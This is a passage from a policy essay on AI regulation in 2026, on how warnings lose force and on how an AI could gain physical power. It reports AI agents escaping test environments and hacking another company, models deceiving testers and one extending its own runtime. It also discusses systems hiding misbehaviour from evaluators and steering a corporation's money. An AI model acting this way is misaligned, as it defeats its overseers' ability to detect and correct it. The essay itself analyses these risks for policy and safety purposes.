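Voluntary agreements can be faster than legislation. After signing the accord, the companies had about three months to hire auditors, less time than Congress usually needs to hold hearings and vote. The accord also includes SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, a notable absence from "Pacing the Frontier". But it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it doesn't remove the pressure to race.

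The government may also have more power in practice than it has in law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a licensing system for new models would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If companies already wait for officials' approval before releasing a model, the word "voluntary" understates how much control the government has. But this control is fragile, because a president can stop exercising it without anyone's permission and a company can test whether it has any legal basis.

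### The bills of December

Hashim and colleagues consider three bills serious attempts to regulate frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills differ in how much they would leave to the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model and would rely on independent organisations to check it.

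The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on November 19 and a discussion draft in early December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

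Two of its provisions go well beyond the earlier bills. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would presumably give a company in Hugging Face's position a clear claim for compensation. The government could also limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

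The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law. A new regulator needs time to hire specialists and write standards, but by the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, AI could automate most of the research the regulator was meant to oversee before those standards applied.

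The bill is also far from becoming law. Beyer was still asking experts for comments in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

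### Europe's ban on "nudification" apps

In the European Union, an AI harm led to a binding rule within a year. Around the start of 2026, people used Musk's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and posted the results publicly. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that a ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply across the EU on December 2. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

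The process was quick because lawmakers already had a bill to add the ban to. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI Act, in November 2025, before the scandal. By late April, the European Parliament and the member states broadly agreed on it, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. The amendment came into force on July 27. The ban took about seven months to become law and eleven to apply.

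The harm was also unusually easy to legislate against. Anyone could see the images, the victims knew they had been targeted, and few companies wanted to defend the product. Attribution was much easier than with hacking and fraud, because nobody doubted that AI had made the images.

In the United States, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker June 2026* (2026), a selective list of AI bills, included only one that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI.

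Both laws respond to misuse, since the software did what its users asked. A nudification ban would not have stopped a spreadsheet agent from attacking a server or required OpenAI to investigate the attack. The ban closely matches the harm that prompted it, which gives some reason to doubt that a visible harm will lead to general regulation of AI.

The same European amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies and regulators had argued that the necessary technical standards were not ready, which is a real difficulty. The EU did not postpone duties for providers of general-purpose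 models, which had applied since August 2025. European governments were completing the amendment in the week that OpenAI admitted to the breach.

### How much of the response the breach caused

The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI admitted the breach, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill was the core of a draft Obernolte and Trahan had published seven weeks earlier. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act had probably also started before July 21, since two days is very little time to write a bill and find a cosponsor from the other party. The AI Incident Reporting Act dates from June. Bullock traces the wider shift in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, after months in which officials had dismissed the danger.

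The bills' contents are better evidence of what prompted them than their timing. In June, the leading proposal would have suspended state AI laws for three years. By December, all three main bills left stronger state laws alone and gave the government power to block a model. The SAFE AI Act's rules on testing before internal use and on liability for unintended attacks closely match the breach, and concern about jobs would not have led to either provision. The Act's limits on the speed of development fit better with the fear of automated AI research, which was also the subject of "Pacing the Frontier".

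The sponsors cite the breach. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Politicians often cite the latest news to support something they already wanted, so her statement is weak evidence that the breach changed her mind and better evidence that she expected the breach to persuade others.

In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) gave several reasons for Congress to act: researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", disruption to the economy and national security, and AI advancing faster than the companies had expected. He had been hearing about the danger to humanity for years, so the breach may have mattered to him mainly as an example that voters could understand.

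The November elections would have made AI a higher political priority even without the incidents. Moran and Trahan, who sponsored the two bills of July 23, have since published articles urging their parties to answer voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election. Encryption also competed for attention in early December, when the National Security Agency called for immediate action on it after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The task force maintained that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

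Mythos most likely started the federal response, and the breach changed its content by adding misaligned agents to a debate that had been mostly about hackers. Without the breach, Congress would probably still have had a FRONTIER Act by the end of the year, but a White House agreement for companies to stop their own models from entering other people's computers seems less likely.

### Speed, scope and force

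Governments responded fairly quickly. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, and its deadline for hiring auditors fell about five months after it. Even so, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called the incidents a "warning shot" and said AI's progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They knew how long legislation takes because they had all got AI safety laws through a legislature.

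Binding rules are much slower. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by the end of January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, most of its measures would apply from the end of July 2028, two years after the breach. In the earlier example, the fast forecast has a superhuman AI researcher arriving in September 2027, 14 months after the breach. Those measures would be in time only if dangerous physical capability arrived more than 10 months after that researcher. The emergency powers could close some of this gap if officials recognised the danger and were willing to stop a valuable product.

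The broadest measures have the least force. The December bills would cover testing, internal use, liability and the pace of research, but none is law. The accord covers unexpected behaviour by models but has no penalties. The rules that courts and regulators can enforce deal with fake nude images or with disasters on the scale of 50 casualties.

If another developer's agents broke into a company next week and did as little damage as OpenAI's did, the task force would expect to hear about it. But California's law would not clearly require the developer to report it, and New York's law would not yet be in force.

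## How repeated warnings lose their force

The Hugging Face breach got attention partly because nothing quite like it had happened before, which would not be true of a tenth breach. Repeated warnings can lose their force as people get used to harms that never seem to lead to anything worse. Warnings can also stop while the danger remains, because a more capable AI system may hide its misbehaviour or its developers may have trained away only the part they can see.

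### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-known study of normalisation concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket joint, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had known for years that gas was eroding these seals, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated why NASA kept flying the shuttle. She called the pattern "the normalization of deviance", a term popularised by her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

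In her account, the same five steps kept recurring:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded seal.
2. NASA officially acknowledged that the damage might be dangerous.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back safely.

At each review, engineers compared the new O-ring damage with what they had accepted last time. The standard therefore loosened a great deal between 1977 and 1986, although nobody decided to loosen it. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". A second seal had held every time, so NASA waived its own requirements for the O-rings, and engineers worked on a better design with little urgency.

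Small increases in the damage people accept add up quickly. Suppose engineers will accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have already accepted. After ten increases of 20%, they will accept about six times the original damage. The 20% is invented, but the same thing happens with any standard that people reset after each exception.

The safe flights were also less reassuring than they seemed. Before the disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 missions without a failure. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of losing the shuttle, 24 safe flights in a row would have happened about 38% of the time.

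In *System Effects*, Vaughan stresses that the decisions made sense to the people who made them. A damaged seal was often followed by a flight with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that engineers thought they were unlikely to recur. Others happened so often that they seemed normal for the shuttle. NASA stopped flights to repair obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but did not delay them to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

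Senior officials knew about the erosion, but they depended on the engineers closest to the problem to tell them how serious it was. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority. An external safety panel was independent, but it inspected too rarely and seldom heard about problems that engineers had not already classed as serious.

### The same pattern at AI companies

AI developers also work with a product that constantly does unexpected things. Models cheat on tests and invent results, and most of these incidents do no harm, so an engineer who sees another strange log entry has good reason to expect it to be harmless too. OpenAI's response to the signs it saw in May and June 2026 resembles NASA's, because the company let an ambiguous problem continue and acted after a server crashed.

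However, eight weeks at one company is weak evidence of normalisation. Vaughan traced a standard that shifted over years of formal reviews, whereas the OpenAI managers in charge did not know about the agents' message board, so they could not have got used to it. OpenAI's rules also became stricter after the breach. Better evidence would be a written safety standard that a company loosened each time a model failed to meet it.

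Vaughan's findings are a warning for the external auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire by December 31. An auditor who sees only the incidents that a company's staff consider serious will miss whatever the staff have got used to. After a second shuttle disaster in 2003, NASA set up a centre to re-examine recurring problems that engineers had judged safe. AI companies could similarly compare each new incident with the standard they wrote before the first one.

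The public doesn't hold formal reviews, but people can follow the same steps on their own. Someone reads that an AI has hacked a company, notices no effect on their own life and expects the next hack to be harmless too. Early warnings also tend to look minor, because people would call a very harmful event a disaster rather than a warning. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, many people found it funny because it obviously couldn't carry out its threats.

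### The Lemoine effect

Normalisation starts with a real danger that people learn to live with. In *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem that starts with a false alarm. They name it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, every alarm about AI is first raised too early, by the most easily alarmed person. Other people correctly dismiss the alarm, given what the technology can do at the time. By the time the technology has improved, society has learned not to take the issue seriously, so it is hard to raise again.

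Yudkowsky and Soares think LaMDA was probably not conscious, and they are more interested in how people reacted. Science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a bright red line, but the first machines to make that claim were imitating human writing. People therefore crossed what Yudkowsky and Soares call a "dull reddish-brown line" and got used to ignoring it, and they may keep ignoring it as it gradually becomes redder.

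Yudkowsky and Soares see the same thing happening with more dangerous behaviour. Bing's chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear codes. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceived the researchers who were testing them. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, tried to change its own code to get more time for its work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these systems were weak and that nobody knows whether they were really being deceptive or playing the part of a rogue AI. They think such unimpressive cases have left researchers "inoculated against concern".

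Not every alarm comes too early. The Hugging Face breach was an attack on a real company, and governments responded to it more seriously than they had to any laboratory test. The people raising the alarm have also changed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of companies building frontier models are calling for a slowdown. Critics can accuse a chief executive of marketing, but they can't dismiss a whole industry as easily as they dismissed one engineer.

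People who dismiss a false alarm make a mistake only if they then assume that what was true of one system will be true of a much more capable one. Opinion polls provide some evidence of how often people make this assumption.

### What the polls show

If people were getting used to AI's dangers, their concern should have fallen as incidents accumulated. The best test is a question that pollsters repeat in the same words, since small changes in wording can alter the answers. Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that people often choose a middle answer when offered one. In all five, more people still viewed AI negatively than positively.

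Pew Research Center (2026) has one of the longest polling records, having asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup has repeatedly asked whether AI will reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allow comparisons over shorter periods.

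| View | Earlier results | Latest result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 | Rose sharply, then held |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | 75%, then 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 | Rose |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 | Rose sharply |
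| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 | Held |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | 62% in 2024 | 67% in February 2026 | Rose slightly |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | About the same in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | Held |

Concern about AI has held steady or risen since 2023. The largest jump in Pew's figures came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. A product people could try themselves seems to have changed more minds than any incident in the next three years.

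Pew's latest survey ended a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach, so it can't show the breach's effect. Quinnipiac polled Americans before and after the breach, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed. A late September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, also suggests little change. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Gottfried and colleagues had found 63% in February, though 16% of their respondents were not sure.

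Fear of an AI catastrophe followed a different pattern. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a YouGov survey from late 2024 in which 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. That is lower than the 2023 figure for either liberals or conservatives, so worry had probably fallen, as we would expect if people were getting used to the idea. But YouGov found that worry rose again during 2025, so any such effect didn't last. By September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) was reporting a rapid increase in concern about AI generally.

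People who say they know AI well are at least as worried about it as others. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about human extinction, compared with 36% of everyone. Young adults use AI unusually heavily, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of Americans under 30 expect it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) connects young people's growing concern with jobs, so their worries may have little to do with misalignment.

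The divide between political groups has also grown. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. Three years later, liberals were more likely to worry, by 17 points. One possible reason is that liberals distrust the current administration. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. If warnings alarm only one side, average concern can rise without making it easier to pass a law that needs votes from both parties.

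### How repetition can build concern

Optimists reply that people may become more worried with each incident, because a series of break-ins is harder to dismiss as a freak event than a single one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems are dangerously hard to control, and that each incident is twice as likely if this is true. Three incidents would raise the estimate to 67%.

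That calculation counts each incident as separate evidence, but people learn little more from three break-ins with the same known cause than from one. Someone who is no more worried by the third may be reasoning correctly. Concern should grow when incidents involve different companies, different models or a more serious kind of misbehaviour. Normalisation does the most damage when people treat such an incident as a repeat of an old one.

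The polls support the optimists on public concern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that a series of warnings in September 2026 came as worry was growing in Britain too. Polls can't show whether newspapers gave later incidents less space than the first, which would test more directly whether the incidents were losing force. They also provide little evidence about the engineers and managers who decide whether to stop a test.

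### Concern is not the same as priority

People who sincerely worry about AI may still choose a candidate because of food prices. About eight in ten adults, including large majorities of both parties, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But the question was about the goals of AI policy, so respondents did not have to weigh AI against other issues, such as prices or health care.

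Even voters who care a lot about AI have no obvious party to reward. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders write that AI data centres had become prominent in major races before the November elections. A nearby data centre is easier to campaign about than an AI agent that breaks out of a test.

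Many people are also more worried about misuse than misalignment. Two months after the breach, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Their preferred policies would still help with misalignment. Eighty-six percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

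People's behaviour fits Vaughan's idea of normalisation better than their opinions do. NASA knew that the seals were eroding and kept flying. Similarly, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although the wording of the question changed slightly. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries. This is only weak evidence of normalisation, because someone can use a chatbot and still want strict rules for more powerful systems.

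Resignation may be a bigger problem than complacency. Fox News found that 63% of American voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a figure that had stayed much the same since 2023. People who expect the government to fail have little reason to demand regulation, and politicians may mistake their silence for indifference.

### When warnings stop but the danger remains

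The problem described so far is how people respond to incidents they can see. Carlsmith argues that incidents may become rarer as AI systems become more capable, whether or not developers have solved the underlying problem.

A weak system that seeks power tends to do it clumsily. A more capable one can work out what its developers are looking for, predict which attempts they would detect, and avoid those. If it wants to be released, it has a reason to behave well until then. Developers may conclude that they have solved the problem, or that the earlier misbehaviour was just a sign of low intelligence. Carlsmith compares this to an adult who easily spots a small child's lies but may not catch those of a cleverer adult.

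In the worst case, there might be hardly any period of obvious misbehaviour. A system has to understand how the world works to want money or computing power for its plans, and with that understanding it could also foresee what would happen if people caught it taking them. Carlsmith presents this as a possibility and points out that people may also get better at detecting misbehaviour.

Training can also hide a problem without any plan on the system's part. Carlsmith's report includes an example from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his program tested the new organism in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved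 to copy themselves only some of the time, so some passed the test and went back to copying themselves quickly.

These organisms did not intend to deceive anyone. Ofria's test removed those that looked fast, so those that looked slow remained. AI training carries a similar risk, because it rewards a model for behaviour its developers approve of, and they can judge only the behaviour they see. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models misbehaved less often when they recognised they were being tested.

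Yudkowsky and Soares give another example of developers treating a symptom. After early models claimed to be conscious, companies trained or instructed later ones to avoid such claims. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4 described a model that treats its own consciousness as an open question. That is arguably the most accurate answer available, and better than letting a model repeat science fiction. But if an AI model did become conscious, its developer would already have suppressed the most obvious sign.

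The events of 2026 do not yet show warnings disappearing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very capable, yet they wrote freely about what they were doing. A developer who penalises agents for writing about breaking rules might end up with agents that still break them but no longer write about it.

### What a quiet year would prove

The more likely a misaligned system would have been to reveal itself, the more reassuring a year without incidents is.

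Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's AI systems are misaligned. Even aligned systems have accidents, so assume that they have a 10% chance of causing an alarming incident in any year. Let *s* be the chance that misaligned systems cause one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the systems are misaligned after a year without incidents is:

0.5 × (1 − *s*) / [0.5 × (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × 0.9]

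| Chance that misaligned systems reveal themselves in a year | Chance of misalignment after a quiet year | Chance of misalignment after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 44% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |

If misaligned systems reveal themselves 90% of the time, a quiet year lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 10%. If they do so only 30% of the time, a quiet year lowers it only to about 44%, but an incident would still be strong evidence, raising it to 75%. In the last row, misaligned systems cause incidents no more often than aligned ones, so neither a quiet year nor an incident changes the estimate.

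Training could lower *s* from 90% to 30% without changing what the systems are trying to do. An observer who did not realise this would think the risk had fallen to 10% when it was about 44%. If each year were independent, it would take nine quiet years to bring the correct estimate below 10%, much longer than the forecasts for automated AI research allow. The years would probably not be independent, because a system that hid successfully one year would be likely to do so again the next.

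Developers can make a year without warning signs more informative by raising *s*, the chance that a misaligned system would give itself away. They could give a model realistic opportunities to misbehave, keep some tests out of its training, and check its actions against its written reasoning. Finding nothing is good evidence against misalignment if these checks would probably have exposed it, but not if developers have stopped looking or the model can recognise every test.

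### Whether failures teach real fixes

The argument so far is based on the assumption that developers mostly remove symptoms. But engineers also learn real fixes from failures, which is the best reason to expect fewer incidents to mean less danger. An accident shows them in detail how a system fails in the real world, which they may not be able to predict. They can then reproduce the failure, find the conditions that cause it and test a remedy.

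Unlike accident investigators in other industries, who cannot crash the same aeroplane twice, AI developers can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition at a time. OpenAI used this method after the breach to measure how much its standing instructions and other safeguards reduced the agents' attacks. Companies also have strong financial reasons to fix faults. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

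*If Anyone Builds It* contrasts AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire. Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies are not yet able to learn from failures as NASA did. Investigators of the fire found a worn wire, flammable materials, and a cabin full of pure oxygen. They also found that the crew could not open the hatch until they had released the pressure inside, using controls that were behind the fire. Engineers could change each of these things. NASA's spacecraft then worked on 15 of the next 16 missions, and six of the seven crews it sent to land on the moon got there.

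Yudkowsky and Soares also use aviation as an example. Every plane crash in the United States leads to an exhaustive investigation, and fatal accidents now happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. AI developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to the equivalent of a worn wire, because its inner workings come from training and nobody designed them part by part. In August 2025, chatbots were still telling users what they wanted to hear, months after reports had linked this behaviour to psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't know that mercury is the poison.

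Engineers can sometimes make a system safer without fully understanding it. A company can cut off an agent's internet access or have a second model check its actions without knowing why the agent tried to break in. These measures limit the damage whatever the cause, but they leave the cause in place for the next model.

Carlsmith points to another difference, which applies even if researchers learn much more about how models work. An aeroplane doesn't try to look safer than it is, so if engineers repair it badly, the fault will probably show up again in tests or in flight. If developers repair a misaligned AI badly, the model may do better on their tests because it has learned to pass them. The damage from a plane crash also stays in one place, while an AI system that escaped and gained power could become steadily harder to stop, so AI developers have less room to learn by trial and error.

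NASA's later history complicates the comparison further, because the agency that learned so much from Apollo 1 also lost *Challenger*. NASA's engineers thought they understood the damage to the booster seals, but the official investigation found that they did not. Afterwards, NASA reviewed every critical part, began tracking problems over time and gave astronauts a role in launch decisions. It also created a safety office, but without the direct authority the investigators had asked for. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again, and each successful flight strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle.

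In 2003, a piece of insulating foam damaged the shuttle *Columbia*, killing another seven people. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a piece of about the same size and doubted that it was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." Many people at NASA thought the accident had nothing in common with *Challenger*, because the agency had changed so much since then. Vaughan adds that some of those changes may have prevented other accidents, though nobody can count accidents that didn't happen.

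NASA's experience suggests that even a good fix needs people to maintain it after the shock fades. OpenAI's rule about pausing after severe alerts is only a few months old, and it will be hardest to follow when a deadline is approaching after a long run of false alarms.

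## How money from digital harm could buy physical capability

The pessimists' second reply is that an AI system could turn digital gains into physical capability. To do so, it would have to gain money, keep control of it, buy goods or labour, and direct what it bought towards some purpose. Completing the early steps does not guarantee the later ones. For example, a thief can steal money but lose control of it when a bank freezes the accounts, and an employer can pay for labour but fail to direct it if the workers ignore instructions.

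The money could belong to people who misuse AI, to companies that sell it, or to AI systems acting for themselves. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others. For example, an AI system has neither the soldiers of a state with stolen money nor the bank account and legal identity of a company.

### North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea is the clearest example of digital theft paying for weapons. According to South China Morning Post's *North Korean hackers stole US$2 billion to fund weaponry, UN report reveals*, a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions estimated in 2019 that the country's hackers had raised up to $2 billion for its weapons programmes. Five years later, the panel estimated the proceeds at around $3 billion over the six years to 2023. DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* (2024) adds that the money reportedly covered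 as much as 40% of the cost of the country's weapons of mass destruction.

The 40% figure is rough because North Korea publishes no accounts, and stolen money that pays for fuel imports can free other money for missiles. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) also describes the estimate as covering both hacking and other illicit finance.

Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it. The team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) covers later thefts, including about $1.4 billion taken from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The team also found evidence linking the money to military purchases. According to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*, North Korean officials used stablecoins, cryptocurrencies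 designed to hold a steady value, to trade military equipment and raw materials such as copper, which goes into munitions.

The largest theft came in late October 2026, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reports in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that most of the money was gone in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

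The table's estimates of North Korea's thefts come from different organisations and do not add up exactly to TRM Labs' total of $12.8 billion since 2017. The State Department's figure for 2025 appears in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

| Period | Estimated thefts | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six years to 2023 | About $3 billion | UN panel |
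| 2024 | $1.2 billion | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
| 2025 | More than $2 billion | US State Department |
| 2026, to October 30 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

*North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026) puts the amount taken from Binance at 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product for 2025. By November 23, the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of it, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). That left the hackers with about $3.5 billion, or roughly 12% of a year's GDP.

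The hackers' thefts could strengthen North Korea's forces because they supplied foreign currency, the one thing the country still needed. It already had weapons factories, engineers, a large army and a government that could order people to work. An AI system with the same $3.5 billion would have to hire or build these.

North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts also give reason to doubt that warnings work. Official bodies had linked the thefts to weapons, a clear physical danger, since at least 2019, and they knew who was responsible. TRM Labs calculates that North Korea's share of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks worldwide still rose from 7% in 2020 to 85% in 2026. Sanctions and seizures have probably kept the total down, but they did not stop the thefts from growing.

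### AI's part in the thefts

Nobody has measured how much AI contributed to these thefts. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, told Bloomberg that TraderTraitor's recent techniques point to extensive use of AI, according to EconoTimes. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) reports that some security experts think the hackers use AI to study their targets and approach employees convincingly. They infer this mainly from how complex and precise the recent attacks were. TRM Labs mentioned another explanation alongside AI, that the hackers had begun meeting their targets in person.

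The evidence is more direct in a scheme the FBI calls FaceStealer, which took more than $400 million over 18 months. The hackers lured people in the cryptocurrency industry into fake video meetings and sometimes showed them deepfakes of well-known figures (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). An FBI agent said it was unclear whether the scheme played any part in the Binance theft.

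The victim's own AI tools can also be a weak point. Binance said that the hackers had used one of its internal AI tools as an intermediate step in their attack. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google found a similar case, in which a suspected North Korean group abused AI coding assistants at cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. If a company gives an AI tool broad access to its systems, anyone who takes control of the tool gets that access too.

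North Korea's hackers were stealing large sums before today's AI. In 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, they took about $620 million in a single theft. AI may therefore matter less to North Korea than to groups that could not previously have attempted such a theft. Experts think TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members, though it can draw on a state that trains thousands of hackers and protects them from arrest. A dozen criminals in a country with working police would find it harder to spend $3 billion.

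### The profits of AI companies

An AI company can complete all four steps lawfully and in public. Customers pay it, a bank holds the money, suppliers sell it chips and electricity, and its managers decide what to do with them. The result is mostly data centres, which are physical infrastructure.

Some of the AI industry's money goes to political groups on both sides of the debate over regulation, though the opponents of regulation started with much more. In August 2025, the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds that opposes most state regulation of AI. It reported raising $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

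AI companies have also invested in robots. OpenAI joined a $675 million funding round for the humanoid maker Figure in February 2024, and Google DeepMind develops AI models for controlling robots. Elon Musk runs both an AI company and Tesla, which is building its own humanoid. If the robots described earlier become reliable, these companies will have the money to buy many of them.

A company that profits lawfully from a useful product usually leaves its customers better off, but it does harm if it uses those profits to defeat rules that protect other people. Whether Leading the Future does this depends on whether the rules it opposes are good ones, and honest, well-informed people disagree about that. Its spending still matters to the hopeful argument, because the makers of a product that causes early harms can use the money it earns to resist a response.

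A misaligned AI system could also gain physical power much more easily through a company than through theft. Carlsmith points out that corporations can do far more than individuals but remain limited by human abilities and guided by human values, which would not be true of a fully non-human corporation. Today's AI companies are a long way from that, but an AI system that drafted budgets, negotiated with suppliers and wrote the software for the machines could influence billions of dollars' worth of equipment without owning any of it. It would not need to deceive a bank, because the bank would be dealing with a real company. There is no known case of this, and directors and auditors exist partly to notice unusual spending.

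### What AI agents can earn

The best measure of agents' ability to earn money legitimately is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave agents 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as design, video and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and its acceptable work was worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

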